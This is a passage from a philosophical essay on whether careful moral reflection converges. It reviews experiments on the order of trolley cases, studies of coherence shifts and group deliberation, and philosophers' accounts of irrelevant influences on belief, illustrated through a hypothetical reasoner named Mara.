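A shift in a moral principle could matter much more than a shift in someone's view of runaway boxcars, because people use principles to judge new cases. The doctrine of double effect is one principle that would explain the usual pair of verdicts. It holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming someone as a side effect of pursuing it. The man on the bridge is harmed as a means, because his body stops the boxcar, while the man on the side track is harmed as a side effect.

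At the end of both experiments, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked participants whether killing one person as a means of saving several is better than, worse than or the same as killing one as a side effect of saving several. They counted "worse" as accepting the doctrine of double effect. In 2012 they also reversed the order of a second pair of cases, about moral luck, in which the same careless act harms no one in one case and kills someone in the other.

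| Who answered, and what varied | Accepted the doctrine after the order that favours seeing a difference | Accepted it after the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, philosophers, Switch and Push | 62% | 46% |
| 2012, philosophers, both pairs of cases | 70% | 28% |
| 2012, ethics PhDs, both pairs of cases | 62% | 29% |
| 2015, philosophers, Switch and Push or a similar case | 59% | 62% |

The 2012 figures are surprising, because the philosophers had read every case by the time they answered and most must have known the doctrine for years. But in the larger study (last row), the order of the cases made no detectable difference to which principle philosophers accepted. Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that this study put the disaster questions between the cases and the questions about principles, left out the moral luck cases, and instructed half the participants to reflect. Only 66 philosophers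 answered under conditions close to the original ones without already knowing about research of this kind, too few to rule out a shift as large as the first. The drop from 70 to 28 per cent needs to be replicated before anyone relies heavily on it.

The 2015 study did find that principles can depend on which cases a person has met. Instead of Push, some participants saw a case called Drop, in which a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim, so nobody touches him. Among philosophers who saw Drop, 32 per cent said that harming someone face to face in order to help others is morally better than doing so impersonally, compared with 22 per cent of those who saw Push. This is closer to what happens when Mara's early reading leads her to different later books.

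Schwitzgebel concludes that philosophers' skill lies largely in finding principles to justify verdicts they reached for other reasons. Jeremy Pierce, a commenter who thinks moral judgement starts from particular cases, objected that looking for the principles behind one's verdicts is the right way to do ethics. Rawls recommended roughly the same thing. Schwitzgebel replied that his complaint was that the verdicts had been shaped by something the philosophers themselves would not accept as a reason. Both points seem right to me, and together they give reason to doubt that reflective equilibrium will remove the influence of order. If people fit their principles to their verdicts, whatever influenced the verdicts will also influence the principles, and more consistent people will spread it to more of their judgements.

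In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, the philosopher Regina Rini doubts that the experiments reached what Rawls called considered judgements, which she notes must also be stable over time. Philosophers had met these cases before, and those with a considered view would presumably repeat it whatever the order. Most may have done so, since by her account of the 2012 results, order changed the answers of 42 per cent of philosophers and 34 per cent of ethics specialists on the doctrine of double effect. She thinks the best explanations of the changed answers involve fleeting or uncertain reactions, which a careful philosopher would not build a theory on.

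The 2015 study partly answers Rini. Forty per cent of the philosophers said they already had a stable opinion on the trolley problem and the doctrine, yet the order of the cases affected their judgements no less than it affected those of the other philosophers. Either those opinions were stable and Rini's explanation fails, or philosophers can't reliably tell which of their judgements are stable, which Rini grants would also be a problem. Mara would face the same problem when deciding which of her convictions to keep.

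### One counterexample, six hours later

These experiments measured people's views within minutes of the cases. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, tested whether an effect lasts until the evening. They recruited 195 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and had them judge six short stories in the morning. Only one group's last story was about a surgeon who could kill one patient and use the organs to save five. Everyone then used an unnumbered slider to show how far they agreed that, in matters of life and death, one should do whatever it takes to save the most lives.

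People usually agree strongly with that principle, and they almost all think the surgeon must not kill the patient. People who had just read about the surgeon agreed with the principle less. Among the 67 people who came back about six hours later, the gap between the groups was 0.79 standard deviations in the morning and 0.59 in the evening. A wish to look consistent probably doesn't explain the evening gap, because the surgeon did not appear in that session and the slider made it hard for people to repeat an earlier answer from memory.

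Horne and colleagues call this belief revision, but they took no rating before the stories, so they infer the change from the difference between two groups. Two thirds of the participants did not return, though this is less of a concern because their morning ratings were not reliably different from those of people who did. A larger limit for the question of order is that the control group never saw the counterexample. The experiment shows that seeing it matters, but does not test what would happen if everyone saw it at different times.

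It does bear on entrenchment, though. Horne and colleagues cite older research in which people with strong views on the death penalty read evidence against their position and often came away holding it more firmly. The story about the surgeon instead made people less sure of their view. They suggest that people find it harder to dismiss their own reaction to a case than a statistic from outside. If that is right, Mara might stay attached to Singer however many graphs she sees, yet change her mind after one well-chosen example, and someone whose reflection went wrong early could still correct it.

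### When the considerations themselves change weight

The toy model assumed that a person discounts arguments against her current view. Psychologists have found that as people lean towards a conclusion, they re-rate the considerations on both sides to fit it better. They call this broader effect a coherence shift.

Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004), in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, asked people to choose between two job offers and to rate the features of the jobs before, during and after the choice. People came to rate the features of the job they chose more favourably than they had at first, and the features of the other job less favourably. In one experiment, a single feature that decisively favoured one offer caused the shift. In another, the ratings also diverged without a decisive feature.

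In *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories*, Simon, Snow and Read report that when people judged a complicated legal case, their verdict followed from the evidence, but their assessment of the evidence also moved towards the verdict they were reaching. When people switched verdicts, their assessment of the facts switched too.

Suppose that Mara leans slightly towards prioritising present poverty after a conversation about malaria. Without hearing any new argument, she may begin to give more weight to the identity of a victim and to the objection that the distant future is uncertain. She will already have made these changes when she reads Parfit, and a conversation about extinction would have shifted the weights the other way. The legal study suggests that she can still change her mind. But if she does, the weights may shift again to fit her new position, and she will then find it as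 well supported as the old one.

Some of this may not be a mistake. In Rawls's method, people also revise their judgements about cases to fit their principles, but Mara is supposed to notice when she revises something and to have a reason for it.

*Coherence Shifts in Attribute Evaluations* reports five experiments in which people chose between snacks that differed in how pleasant and how nutritious they were. People re-rated these qualities more when the choice was harder, and the re-rating left them more confident. Researchers have also found coherence shifts on complex issues with moral implications. If larger shifts and greater confidence also follow from harder moral choices, ties are a more serious problem than they are in Freivogel's simulations. In the simulations, a person who picks one of two equally good principles at random could still see that the other scores just as well. Real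 people may re-rate the considerations until the tie disappears, and then feel sure of their choice even though the other principle was equally good.

### How many judgements move

Two groups' average answers can differ even if most people would answer the same way in either order. Demaree-Cotton (2014) argues on such grounds in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* that research on framing, which includes the effects of wording and order, does not show moral intuitions to be unreliable enough to threaten moral philosophy. In the 2015 trolley results, for example, the share who rated Push and Switch the same rose from 24 to 45 per cent with the change in order. If the change only ever moves people from unequal to equal ratings, it would do so for just 21 people in 100.

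The true number could be higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the averages. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, make this kind of objection to all earlier work on moral framing, which compared different people. They tested the same people under different framings, for four types of effect, and concluded that the case against the reliability of moral judgements had become stronger. Their design is harder to apply to order, because someone who has already read Push can't then read Switch first.

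The order of cases can also leave a person's verdict unchanged but make her less sure of it, and she will then give it up more easily when she meets the next consideration. Even a modest effect matters when there are many questions. If order had a 21 per cent chance of deciding a person's answer to each of ten unrelated questions, she would have only about a 9 per cent chance of holding the same ten views whichever order she met the cases in. This calculation probably overstates the danger, since researchers chose the trolley cases partly because people's views on them are easy to change. Nobody has run these experiments on whether torturing people for fun is wrong, presumably because nobody expects an effect.

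### From twenty minutes to a lifetime

In a 2009 email that appears to recruit for the first of these experiments, Schwitzgebel and Cushman told academics that participating would take about 15 to 20 minutes. An order effect after 20 minutes shows that people can reach different views early in reflection, which almost everyone in the debate already accepts. The convergence hypothesis is about whether those differences would disappear if people could reflect without a time limit.

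The study by Horne and colleagues was too small and too short to show whether the effect of order lasts. The gap they measured fell from 0.79 to 0.59 standard deviations in six hours, but with only 67 people, that fall could easily be chance. If it was real and continued at the same rate, less than 0.1 would remain after two days, and order would hardly matter for someone who reflected for a year. If it was chance, the gap might last indefinitely.

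Longer-term evidence would have to come from people who have thought about the same cases for decades. The philosopher Michael Otsuka has wondered whether a historical accident shaped his colleagues' views about a third kind of trolley case, in which the side track loops back towards the five, so that the trolley will kill them unless it hits the one. Judith Jarvis Thomson introduced this case alongside Switch, and moral philosophers widely accept turning the trolley in it. When Otsuka instead presented a looping case to undergraduates after a case like Push, before they had seen Switch, most of those who offered an opinion said that killing the one was wrong. This was a show of hands in a lecture, so it is weak evidence by itself. Schwitzgebel mentions in reply that he and Cushman took a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem and found no strong relationship between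 the order in which an author presents the cases and the author's final view. This is mildly encouraging for convergence, although the order in a finished paper may have little to do with the order in which its author first met the cases.

Another commenter, Aaron Maltais, proposed an experiment that would test the hypothesis much more directly. Researchers would tell philosophers about the order effect after they had answered, and let them reconsider. This resembles the condition that two runs count as different endpoints only if each person keeps her values after studying the other's reasoning. Schwitzgebel thought the information might well shrink the effect, but might also enlarge it by making people more anxious to be consistent with their earlier answers. He added that even if answers became stable after such a warning, they might be wrong. That should worry a realist, but for the convergence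 hypothesis it would be enough if both groups settled on the same answers.

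## Do people who deliberate longer come to agree?

In most of the order experiments, people answered alone, without hearing from anyone who disagreed. Mara, by contrast, argues with friends and has years to think. If careful thought leads people towards the same values, we might expect people who have discussed a question for a weekend to agree more than people who are new to it, and people who have studied ethics for a career to agree even more. But people who talk to each other may agree because they want to get along, or because they have all heard the same one-sided arguments.

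### Two minutes in a group of three

In *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (2019), Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues ran experiments on the audiences of two public events, 3,288 people in Buenos Aires and 582 in Vancouver. The Buenos Aires audience heard four stories. In one, parents hiding from soldiers smother their crying baby because the noise would get the whole family killed. In another, a brother and sister have sex once, with contraception, and keep it secret. People privately rated how acceptable the behaviour was, from 0 to 10, and how sure they were. Groups of three then had two minutes per story to agree on a joint rating, and wrote an X if they couldn't. Finally, the Buenos Aires audience rated the stories again in private.

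Between 34 and 56 per cent of people, depending on the story, started with an extreme rating of 0 or 10. Groups agreed less often when their members' ratings were further apart. For a given spread, they agreed more often if one member's rating was about halfway between the other two than if two members started close together and outnumbered the third. They also agreed more often if the members at the extremes were unsure of their ratings and the one in the middle was confident. People with moderate views are usually less sure of them, but 29 per cent of those who gave a rating of 5 put their confidence at 8 or more. The middle member's first rating had the most influence on what the group wrote down. Navajas and colleagues conclude that the groups reached agreement through mediation, which explains the results better than majority rule.

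Some of the agreement lasted into the private ratings. In groups that had agreed, the first opinion of the person at one extreme influenced the final rating of the person at the other extreme, but it had almost no influence in groups that failed to agree.

Discussion did not reliably make people more moderate, though. The average rating in a group moved towards the middle of the scale in 42.5 per cent of debates and away from it in 41.1 per cent, although the moves towards the middle were larger. The influence of the group's middle member helps to explain the moves in both directions. In a group that starts with ratings of 0, 9 and 10, the average is 6.3 but the middle member is at 9, so a compromise near 9 is more extreme than the starting average.

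The people Mara sits with could therefore affect what she agrees to. Suppose she rates the parents' act at 7. If her companions rate it at 4 and 10, she is the mediator, and any agreement will probably be close to her own view. If they rate it at 0 and 1, she is the outlier, and any agreement will probably be much lower. When a procedure requires only that she discuss each case with two other people, which two she meets is part of her route. Navajas and colleagues did not put the same person in two groups, so they could not measure how much the choice of companions matters. Their groups also had only two minutes, which is very little time to hear an argument and answer it.

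### Like-minded and mixed company

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, had 63 Colorado citizens discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. People from mostly liberal Boulder talked to each other, as did people from mostly conservative Colorado Springs. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative, so deliberation drove the two groups further apart.

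*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes two causes that Sunstein has offered for this pattern. In a like-minded group, most of the arguments people raise favour the side the group already leans towards. Members also compare themselves with one another and feel some pressure to keep up.

These causes have different implications for idealised reflection. Somebody who hears eight new arguments for a view and one against it may reasonably move towards the view, as long as she remembers that the selection was lopsided. More reading would correct the imbalance, unless the view had become entrenched by then. Wanting to match the people around her is not a reason to hold any view about civil unions, and a defender of the convergence hypothesis could fairly add it to the list of obvious mistakes.

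Fishkin and colleagues tried to counteract both causes in an event called America in One Room. In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. The organisers assigned them at random to groups of about 13, with moderators trained to hide their own opinions. They gave everyone briefing materials that people with opposing views had checked for balance, and the groups questioned panels of experts who disagreed. Nobody had to reach a joint decision or vote in front of the others. Participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10 in confidential questionnaires before and after the weekend, and a control group of 844 voters answered the same questions without attending.

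Democrats and Republicans had started at opposite poles on 26 of the proposals. Fishkin and colleagues found that the parties moved closer on 22 of these, and that on 19 they either moved significantly closer or ended up on the same side. Support among Republicans for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 per cent. Democrats also became more opposed to cutting refugee numbers, but Republicans moved further, so the gap narrowed. Among Democrats, support for a 15-dollar minimum wage fell from 82 to 59 per cent. People also came to feel warmer towards the other party, by 13 or 14 points on the "feeling thermometer" scale.

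These are large changes for one weekend, but the parties were still far apart afterwards. Their average gap on the 26 proposals fell from 3.9 points to 3.0. On the 21 proposals that had been less polarised, the parties moved significantly closer in only five cases. This fits Fishkin and colleagues' explanation that partisans had formed their views on the most divisive issues without seriously considering the other side, and so had more to learn.

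The weekend combined balanced arguments, mixed groups, moderators and answers given in private, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Information alone probably isn't enough, because in earlier similar events where researchers tested these parts separately, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all.

It is also unclear how far anyone's values changed. Democrats who turned against the more expensive proposals expressed concern about the national debt, and some participants doubted that one minimum wage would suit every region. People can change their positions for reasons like these without changing what they value.

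The design has a more basic limitation as a test of path dependence because everyone received the same materials and attended the same event, which removes many of the differences between routes instead of measuring their effect. Comparing the random groups is a better test. There were about 40, and they should have started with similar mixes of opinion, apart from chance. If their final averages differed by much more than chance and their starting differences would explain, then what happened in each room would have influenced where people ended up. But the comparison would cover only their views on Sunday afternoon.

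### Ten months later

Most of the changes did not last. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, questioned the participants again in July 2020, using their answers on the 26 polarised proposals to place them on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative):

| Issue area | Before the weekend | At the end of it | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
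| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Overall | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Participants kept less than a third of their shift on immigration and about a sixth of their shifts on foreign policy and the economy. The long-term effect on policy views appears to vanish when participants are compared with the control group, whose views also drifted over the period. The weekend did affect people's engagement with politics and how they voted a year later.

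This could be read as support for the convergence hypothesis. People may have settled concerns that pull their views back after an unusual weekend, like the pull in the random-walk calculation. If so, the effects of any particular experience should fade, so the route should matter little in the long run.

But the participants also went home to their usual friends and news sources in the middle of a bitter election campaign. Their surroundings may have drawn them back to their old views, in which case they would have ended up with different views if they had moved to another town. The follow-up can't separate these explanations. An experiment could do so by keeping some participants in balanced company for the ten months and sending the rest home. If both groups returned to their old views, the cause would probably be something in the participants themselves. For now, the reversion mainly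 shows that a change of view at the end of a discussion, even a long and careful one, is poor evidence of where someone's views will finally settle.

### A career of reflection

Professional moral philosophers spend years thinking about ethics and still disagree. Some are consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. Others are deontologists, who think more than results matter, or virtue ethicists, who begin with what a good person is like.

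*Philosophers on Philosophy: The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) describes two surveys of philosophers' views. The first, in 2009, surveyed 931 philosophers from 99 departments on 30 questions. The second, in 2020, covered 1,785 English-speaking philosophers and 100 questions, and also collected information on how philosophers' views had changed since 2009.

That last feature matters because the overall shares don't show how many individuals changed their minds. Suppose that 300 philosophers divide equally among the three theories, and that over eleven years 30 members of each camp leave, half for each of the other two. Each camp also gains 30, so the totals are the same as if nobody had moved, although 90 of the 300 have changed their minds. That much movement would suggest that reflection is still going on, while no movement would suggest that people settle early and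 stay there. A real trend in the totals would be hard to interpret too, because it could come from younger philosophers replacing older ones.

Like Gloor's clusters, a link between philosophers' views and where they trained would be weak evidence of path dependence, because students may choose a department whose outlook they already share. A more informative study would record students' views before graduate school and compare those who thought alike but went to different departments. Even this study would not account for whatever made them choose differently. A department that admitted some of its students by lottery would provide much better evidence.

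A believer in convergence can say that philosophers have not finished reflecting. They have only a few decades, some of which they spend on teaching and committee work, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of two cases still affects their judgements. They also build careers on defending positions, so a philosopher who gives up the view she is known for may suffer professionally. Idealised reflection would remove all these limits.

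Lasting disagreement among philosophers is evidence of divergence, but its strength depends on how soon one expected agreement. Suppose a believer in convergence gave philosophers a 10 per cent chance of agreeing on a theory by now, and a sceptic gave them 1 per cent. Their failure to agree was then 90 per cent likely on the believer's view and 99 per cent likely on the sceptic's, so it favours the sceptic by only 1.1 to 1. If the believer had given them a 60 per cent chance, the same failure would favour the sceptic by about 2.5 to 1. I think the smaller ratio is nearer the truth, and the evidence therefore weak, because few people who know the subject can have expected agreement by now.

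It is weaker still as evidence about Mara's two routes, because philosophers' disagreement could be entirely starting-point dependent.

### Whole societies

Societies change their values over much longer periods than individuals have. The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about their beliefs and priorities. Its best-known result, as Moorhouse and MacAskill summarise it in their Forethought essay, is that as societies industrialise and then move to knowledge-based work, they tend to shift from traditional to secular values and from emphasising survival to emphasising self-expression. This suggests that values in all countries are changing in the same direction, but Jackson and Medvedev's *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024) argues that they have been diverging.

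Both claims can be true. Suppose that on a ten-point scale of self-expression, one country moves from 3 to 5 while another moves from 6 to 9. Both have moved in the same direction, but the gap between them has grown from 3 points to 4. They may be heading towards the same values, with one further along, or towards different values, and we can't tell which from a few decades of averages. The averages may also change without anyone reconsidering their values, if people keep the values they grew up with and each generation grows up in different conditions.

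People who believe in moral convergence most readily cite the abolition of slavery, and Smith relied on it too. Scholars dispute whether abolition was inevitable. Some think it depended on a particular campaign in Britain that could have failed or never begun. Others think slavery would have ended anyway, because industrial economies had less use for it, because enslaved people kept resisting, or because enough people were bound to be persuaded by the arguments against it once those arguments were widely heard.

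Moorhouse and MacAskill note that many countries gave up slave trading and slave owning under pressure from Britain, so the number of countries that abolished slavery doesn't settle whether abolition was likely. If 30 countries abolish slavery because one powerful country threatens them, we have observed only one society turning against slavery on its own. We would need to compare societies that faced the question independently, and few of those were left by the nineteenth century.

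Whether abolition was inevitable is also a different question from whether it came from reflection. If industry would have ended slavery everywhere, abolition was inevitable, but its spread is not evidence of where careful thought leads. If abolition needed a lucky campaign, the campaigners' arguments may still be ones that anybody would accept after careful thought, and luck affected only when people heard them. So someone can believe that abolition was highly contingent and also that idealised reflection always leads people to reject slavery. Of the explanations above, only the one on which the arguments were bound to win directly supports the convergence hypothesis.

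The agreement that followed abolition may be better evidence than abolition itself. People can now read the old defences of slavery without fear of a foreign navy, and hardly anyone is persuaded. But these readers grew up in societies that had already condemned slavery, so their rejection of the defences could reflect entrenched views. I doubt that entrenchment is the main explanation, since most of the defences relied on false claims about enslaved people.

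### Agreement without reflection

Trade, pressure and conformity can all make people act alike without convincing anyone of the other side's reasons. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example of trade. Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about littering, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering. They now have the same habits, but if the deal ends, Bob will stop recycling and Annie will litter again, because neither has come to share the other's concern.

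Pressure can also produce what looks at first like shared values. Moorhouse and MacAskill remark that most countries that are not democracies now pretend to be, which shows agreement about what is worth pretending. Such agreement is evidence of the penalties for dissent, and it could have formed around quite different values if another country had been strong enough to insist on them.

Conformity is harder to classify because it can change what people sincerely believe, as it did with the Mormons and polygamy. A belief that someone adopted to fit in may also be a good one, and she may still hold it after a thousand years of careful thought. But if a hundred people hold a view because they copied it from one another, we should not count them as a hundred people who each reached it by their own reflection.

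These causes are also hard to separate from reflection in the experiments. A joint rating in Buenos Aires could be a bargain, so the private ratings afterwards are more informative. The confidential questionnaires in Dallas removed most of the reason to pretend. In ordinary life, the clearest sign is what people do once the reward or threat has gone, but even this can mislead. After thirty years of recycling under the deal, Bob may have come to care about it, and might keep recycling without ever having heard a good argument for it.

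## If routes diverge, is there still a fact about what one should value?

Suppose the convergence hypothesis is false for Mara, so her two older selves stay devoted to different causes even after hearing each other out. A realist can say that at least one of them made a mistake. But a realist can also say that neither did, because relieving poverty and securing the future are both worth a life's work, and people may properly choose either one.

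### Values that not everyone can see

Many realists make an exception for personal tastes. In an example from the philosopher Mark Schroeder, Ronnie loves dancing and so has a reason to go to a party, while Bradley hates dancing and has a reason to stay away. Kirwin (2023), in *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy*, argues that a realist need not conclude that Ronnie's taste creates the value the party has for him. She suggests that valuable things are valuable in themselves, and that people differ in their ability to notice and appreciate them, an ability she calls value-expertise. Similarly, a janitor, an orchid collector and a detective who enter the same study notice different things, all of which are in the room. The janitor sees a banana skin in the wrong bin, the collector sees a rare plant, and the detective sees a possible crime scene.

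People mostly acquire such abilities by accident. Someone may hear what is good in Beethoven because she has sharp ears and grew up in a musical house. Kirwin thinks the accident explains how she came to hear it but gives no reason to think there is nothing good to hear. A person who lacks the ability need not be mistaken, either. Colour-blind people miss something without having false beliefs about colour, and someone who dislikes peanut-butter-cup ice cream misses a small good in the same way.

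Some abilities to appreciate value may exclude each other. Kirwin suspects that if she learned to love opera, she would lose some of her grip on her socialist commitments, which she also regards as a kind of value-expertise. Tolstoy, watching an opera, saw tired performers and a dancing master who earned more in a month than ten labourers earned in a year, and he found it repulsive. Kirwin thinks he was right about the labour and money that went into opera but wrong to deny that it has any value. If such conflicts can't be overcome, nobody could fully appreciate everything of value, even with unlimited time. A realist could then accept that two routes of reflection might lead to different values without either involving an error.

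This helps Mara only if her two older selves don't contradict each other. The one who read Singer first denies that possible people matter, which goes further than failing to appreciate them. If they do matter, she is wrong in the way Tolstoy was. The two also disagree about how to spend a single career. Kirwin thinks many comparisons between values have right answers, though some have none. She thinks a person can deserve blame, for instance, for putting personal loyalty above justice. Choosing between the present poor and the distant future looks more like choosing between loyalty and justice than like choosing an ice cream, since other people's lives depend on it, but that doesn't prove it has a right answer.

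Mara might appeal to how her change of mind felt. Kirwin says that when she came to like Rothko's paintings, she seemed to discover a depth that had been there all along. She argues that people aren't always just impressed by whatever they like now, because she has also felt herself lose an ability. She used to enjoy difficult foreign films and now watches crime series, but she still believes the films are as good as ever. However, both older Maras could feel that they had come to see something, and where they contradict each other, at least one of those feelings is misleading.

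### Why Cohen worried about Oxford

The philosopher G. A. Cohen described a similar predicament in 2000. In 1961 he had chosen Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He later realised that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation tended to accept the distinction between analytic truths, which hold because of what words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic truths, which also depend on how the world is. Harvard-trained ones tended to reject it, though they knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction, apparently because he had gone to Oxford. That disturbed him, because where he studied is no reason to think the distinction sound.

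Finding the cause of a belief need not count against it. *You just believe that because* (White 2010) gives the example of someone who believes that Tom has a baby boy because they remember that the baby's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and also supports it. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) calls an influence irrelevant if it affected a person's belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Parfit's arguments are a relevant influence on Mara's belief that possible people matter, while his book being nearer to hand than Singer's is an irrelevant one.

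The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that such discoveries should not trouble anyone who has good reasons for a belief. On his view, if Mara's arguments are sound, they remain sound however she came across them, and she was lucky to find them first. Vavova objects that this would let people ignore even the most damning evidence about themselves. Someone who learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine should doubt that belief, even though the hypnosis has nothing to do with Maine.

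Vavova develops the objection with an imagined experiment. You watch a short video, read some data on whether pets relieve the suffering of chronically ill elderly patients, and leave convinced that they do. Then the experimenters write to say that hidden images in the video primed half the participants to read the data that way. They can't tell you which half you were in. It would be absurd to reply that you must have been lucky enough to escape the priming, because pet therapy works and you believe it does. You would be relying on the belief that the letter gave you reason to doubt.

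Some philosophers think the same evidence can make more than one conclusion rational. If so, Cohen would have been rational at either university and might see no reason to worry. Vavova replies that the discovery could still be evidence that his belief is false, or that he has failed to meet his own standards of reasoning. A realist has particular reason to agree with her about Mara, because Mara's two older selves can't both be right about possible people, however well they reasoned.

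### When the doubt goes too far

Irrelevant factors influence nearly all beliefs, so if every such influence were a reason for doubt, hardly any belief would survive. Vavova responds by distinguishing merely possible error from probable error. Neither the experimenter nor the participant can rule out that someone once primed her, but only the participant has evidence of a 50 per cent chance of it. Similarly, Mara needn't worry just because some conceivable upbringing would have made her admire cruelty, since one can imagine a life that would have led her to reject almost any belief.

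Vavova proposes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken, where "independent" means setting aside the belief and their arguments for it. Cohen considered Oxford and Harvard equally good at training philosophers, even after his years at Oxford. Yet which one people attended seemed to affect what they believed about the distinction. If there is a fact about the distinction, one of two equally good schools was leading its students to a false belief, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard.

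Mara can put the same test to her own routes. If she missed half the replies to Singer on one route, or was exhausted when she read Parfit, she has reason to trust the other more. But if her only complaint about a route is that it leads people to overrate the distant future, she is assuming what is in dispute.

How far she should lower her confidence depends on how likely it is that the order decided the matter. Let *h* be the chance that it did. Suppose that the question has a yes-or-no answer, that Mara would have got it right if order had played no part, and that order is as likely to favour the wrong answer as the right one. Then her chance of being right is

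(1 − *h*) + *h*/2 = 1 − *h*/2.

When researchers reversed the order of the cases in the trolley experiment, the net change was 21 per cent. If *h* has that value, she should still be almost 90 per cent confident. If she learns that full reflection leads to opposite answers depending only on which book comes first, *h* is 100 per cent and she should be no more confident than if she had tossed a coin. The calculation overstates how confident she should be, because people can get moral questions wrong for many other reasons.

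White thinks the trouble in Cohen's case comes from disagreement. Vavova reports that White considers a version in which Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to believe that if there were any, they would reject the distinction. White grants that this should worry Cohen, and explains the worry as one about disagreement with people who don't exist. Mara's case is similar, because only one of her older selves will ever exist. Vavova answers that possible disagreement is always available, so it can't by itself be what makes some cases worrying. If a dictator had brainwashed everybody, there would be no one to disagree with, but people who found out would still have reason to distrust their beliefs. On Vavova's view, the Mara who took the other route matters only as a sign that something unreliable may have shaped the actual Mara's beliefs.

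Vavova's principle is harder to accept for a person's firmest convictions. Suppose someone showed Mara a route as careful as her own that ended in approval of torture for fun. The principle would require her to set aside her conviction that this is wrong, and all her arguments for it, before judging which route was better. Many people would find it more obvious that torture for fun is wrong than that any two routes are equally good, so they would treat the conclusion as proof that the route was bad. This resembles Dworkin's reply, which looked absurd in the priming experiment. Vavova says that much remains to be worked out about what counts as independent. In practice Mara can put this problem off because nobody has shown her such a route, whereas many thoughtful people disagree about the question of possible people.

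Mara's evidence is usually less definite than a letter from an experimenter. She knows that order affects some people's judgements, but not whether it affected hers. In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi (2023) describes "gray cases", in which learning about an irrelevant factor makes a person worry about a belief but doesn't justify giving it up. He argues that the worry can still give her a practical reason to address it. Mara could reread Parfit and try to state his case as someone who had never heard of Singer would.

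### What changes if there is no independent truth

Cohen could infer that one of the schools was misleading its students only if there was a fact for the students to be wrong about. Idealising subjectivists who learn that Mara's routes diverge can't infer that one route misled her, because on their view there was no single correct answer.

The discovery may still reveal a mistake. According to Vavova, the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield thinks Cohen should really worry that he reasoned in ways his own standards forbid. If Mara believes in giving every author an equal hearing, and Singer's influence led her to give Parfit less of a hearing than others, she has failed by her own standards whether or not there are moral truths. But if she made no such mistake on either route, the anti-realist still needs an account of the values on which the routes differ.

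One option is to accept that there is sometimes no definite fact about what one should value, as people accept borderline cases of baldness. Carlsmith suggests treating idealised values in a similar way. Hardly any of his possible idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks or torturing cats, so it would be a mistake for him to do so, even if those selves disagree about much else. He compares them to a group that can't agree on a voting procedure but unanimously rejects one under which everyone would lose horribly.

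Borderline cases are easy to tolerate when nothing important depends on them. A man who is borderline bald doesn't need the question settled, but Mara has to choose a career, and her two endpoints differ on which one she should choose. Gloor makes a similar distinction in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*. Many gaps in a person's values could be filled without changing her priorities, but the interesting ones leave her without guidance on what to do from day to day.

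### What three endpoints have in common

To see how much guidance remains, the anti-realist can count as valuable for Mara only what all her endpoints agree on. Suppose that there are three. All of them value happiness and knowledge and abhor torture, and they differ only in how much happiness they would give up for a unit of knowledge. The hedonist would give up half a unit, the moderate one unit, and the scholar three. (Nobody can really measure these things so neatly.)

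| Choice | Hedonist | Moderate | Scholar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torture a stranger for fun | No | No | No |
| Give up 1 unit of happiness for 4 of knowledge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Give up 2 units of happiness for 1 of knowledge | No | No | Yes |
| Give up 1 unit of knowledge for 1 of happiness | Yes | Indifferent | No |

Besides showing that torture is wrong, the test settles some trades between happiness and knowledge. Giving up less than half a unit of happiness per unit of knowledge gained is an improvement by every standard, and giving up more than three units is a loss by every standard. The test does not settle trades at rates in between.

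Mara can lose out if she does as she likes there. Suppose she makes the trade in the third row one year, because the scholar in her would approve, and the trade in the last row the next year, because the hedonist would. She gives up two units of happiness for one of knowledge, then gives the knowledge back for one unit of happiness. She ends with one unit of happiness less than she started with and no more knowledge. All three endpoints consider that a loss, though each trade was acceptable to at least one of them. To avoid such losses, Mara has to take account of her earlier choices, and the simplest way is to choose one exchange rate between happiness and knowledge and keep to it.

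Unanimity is also easily broken. If one route in a thousand led to valuing torture, the endpoints would no longer all agree that torture is wrong. Asking what most endpoints agree on avoids this problem and settles more questions. When the endpoints differ only in how much they value knowledge, the majority never goes against the middle endpoint, which here is the moderate.

This stops working once the endpoints differ in more than one way. Suppose they rank three futures, one rich in happiness, one in knowledge and one in freedom. The first endpoint ranks happiness above knowledge and knowledge above freedom. The second ranks knowledge above freedom and freedom above happiness, and the third ranks freedom above happiness and happiness above knowledge. Two of the three prefer happiness to knowledge, two prefer knowledge to freedom, and two prefer freedom to happiness. So whichever future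 Mara chooses, most of her endpoints prefer another.

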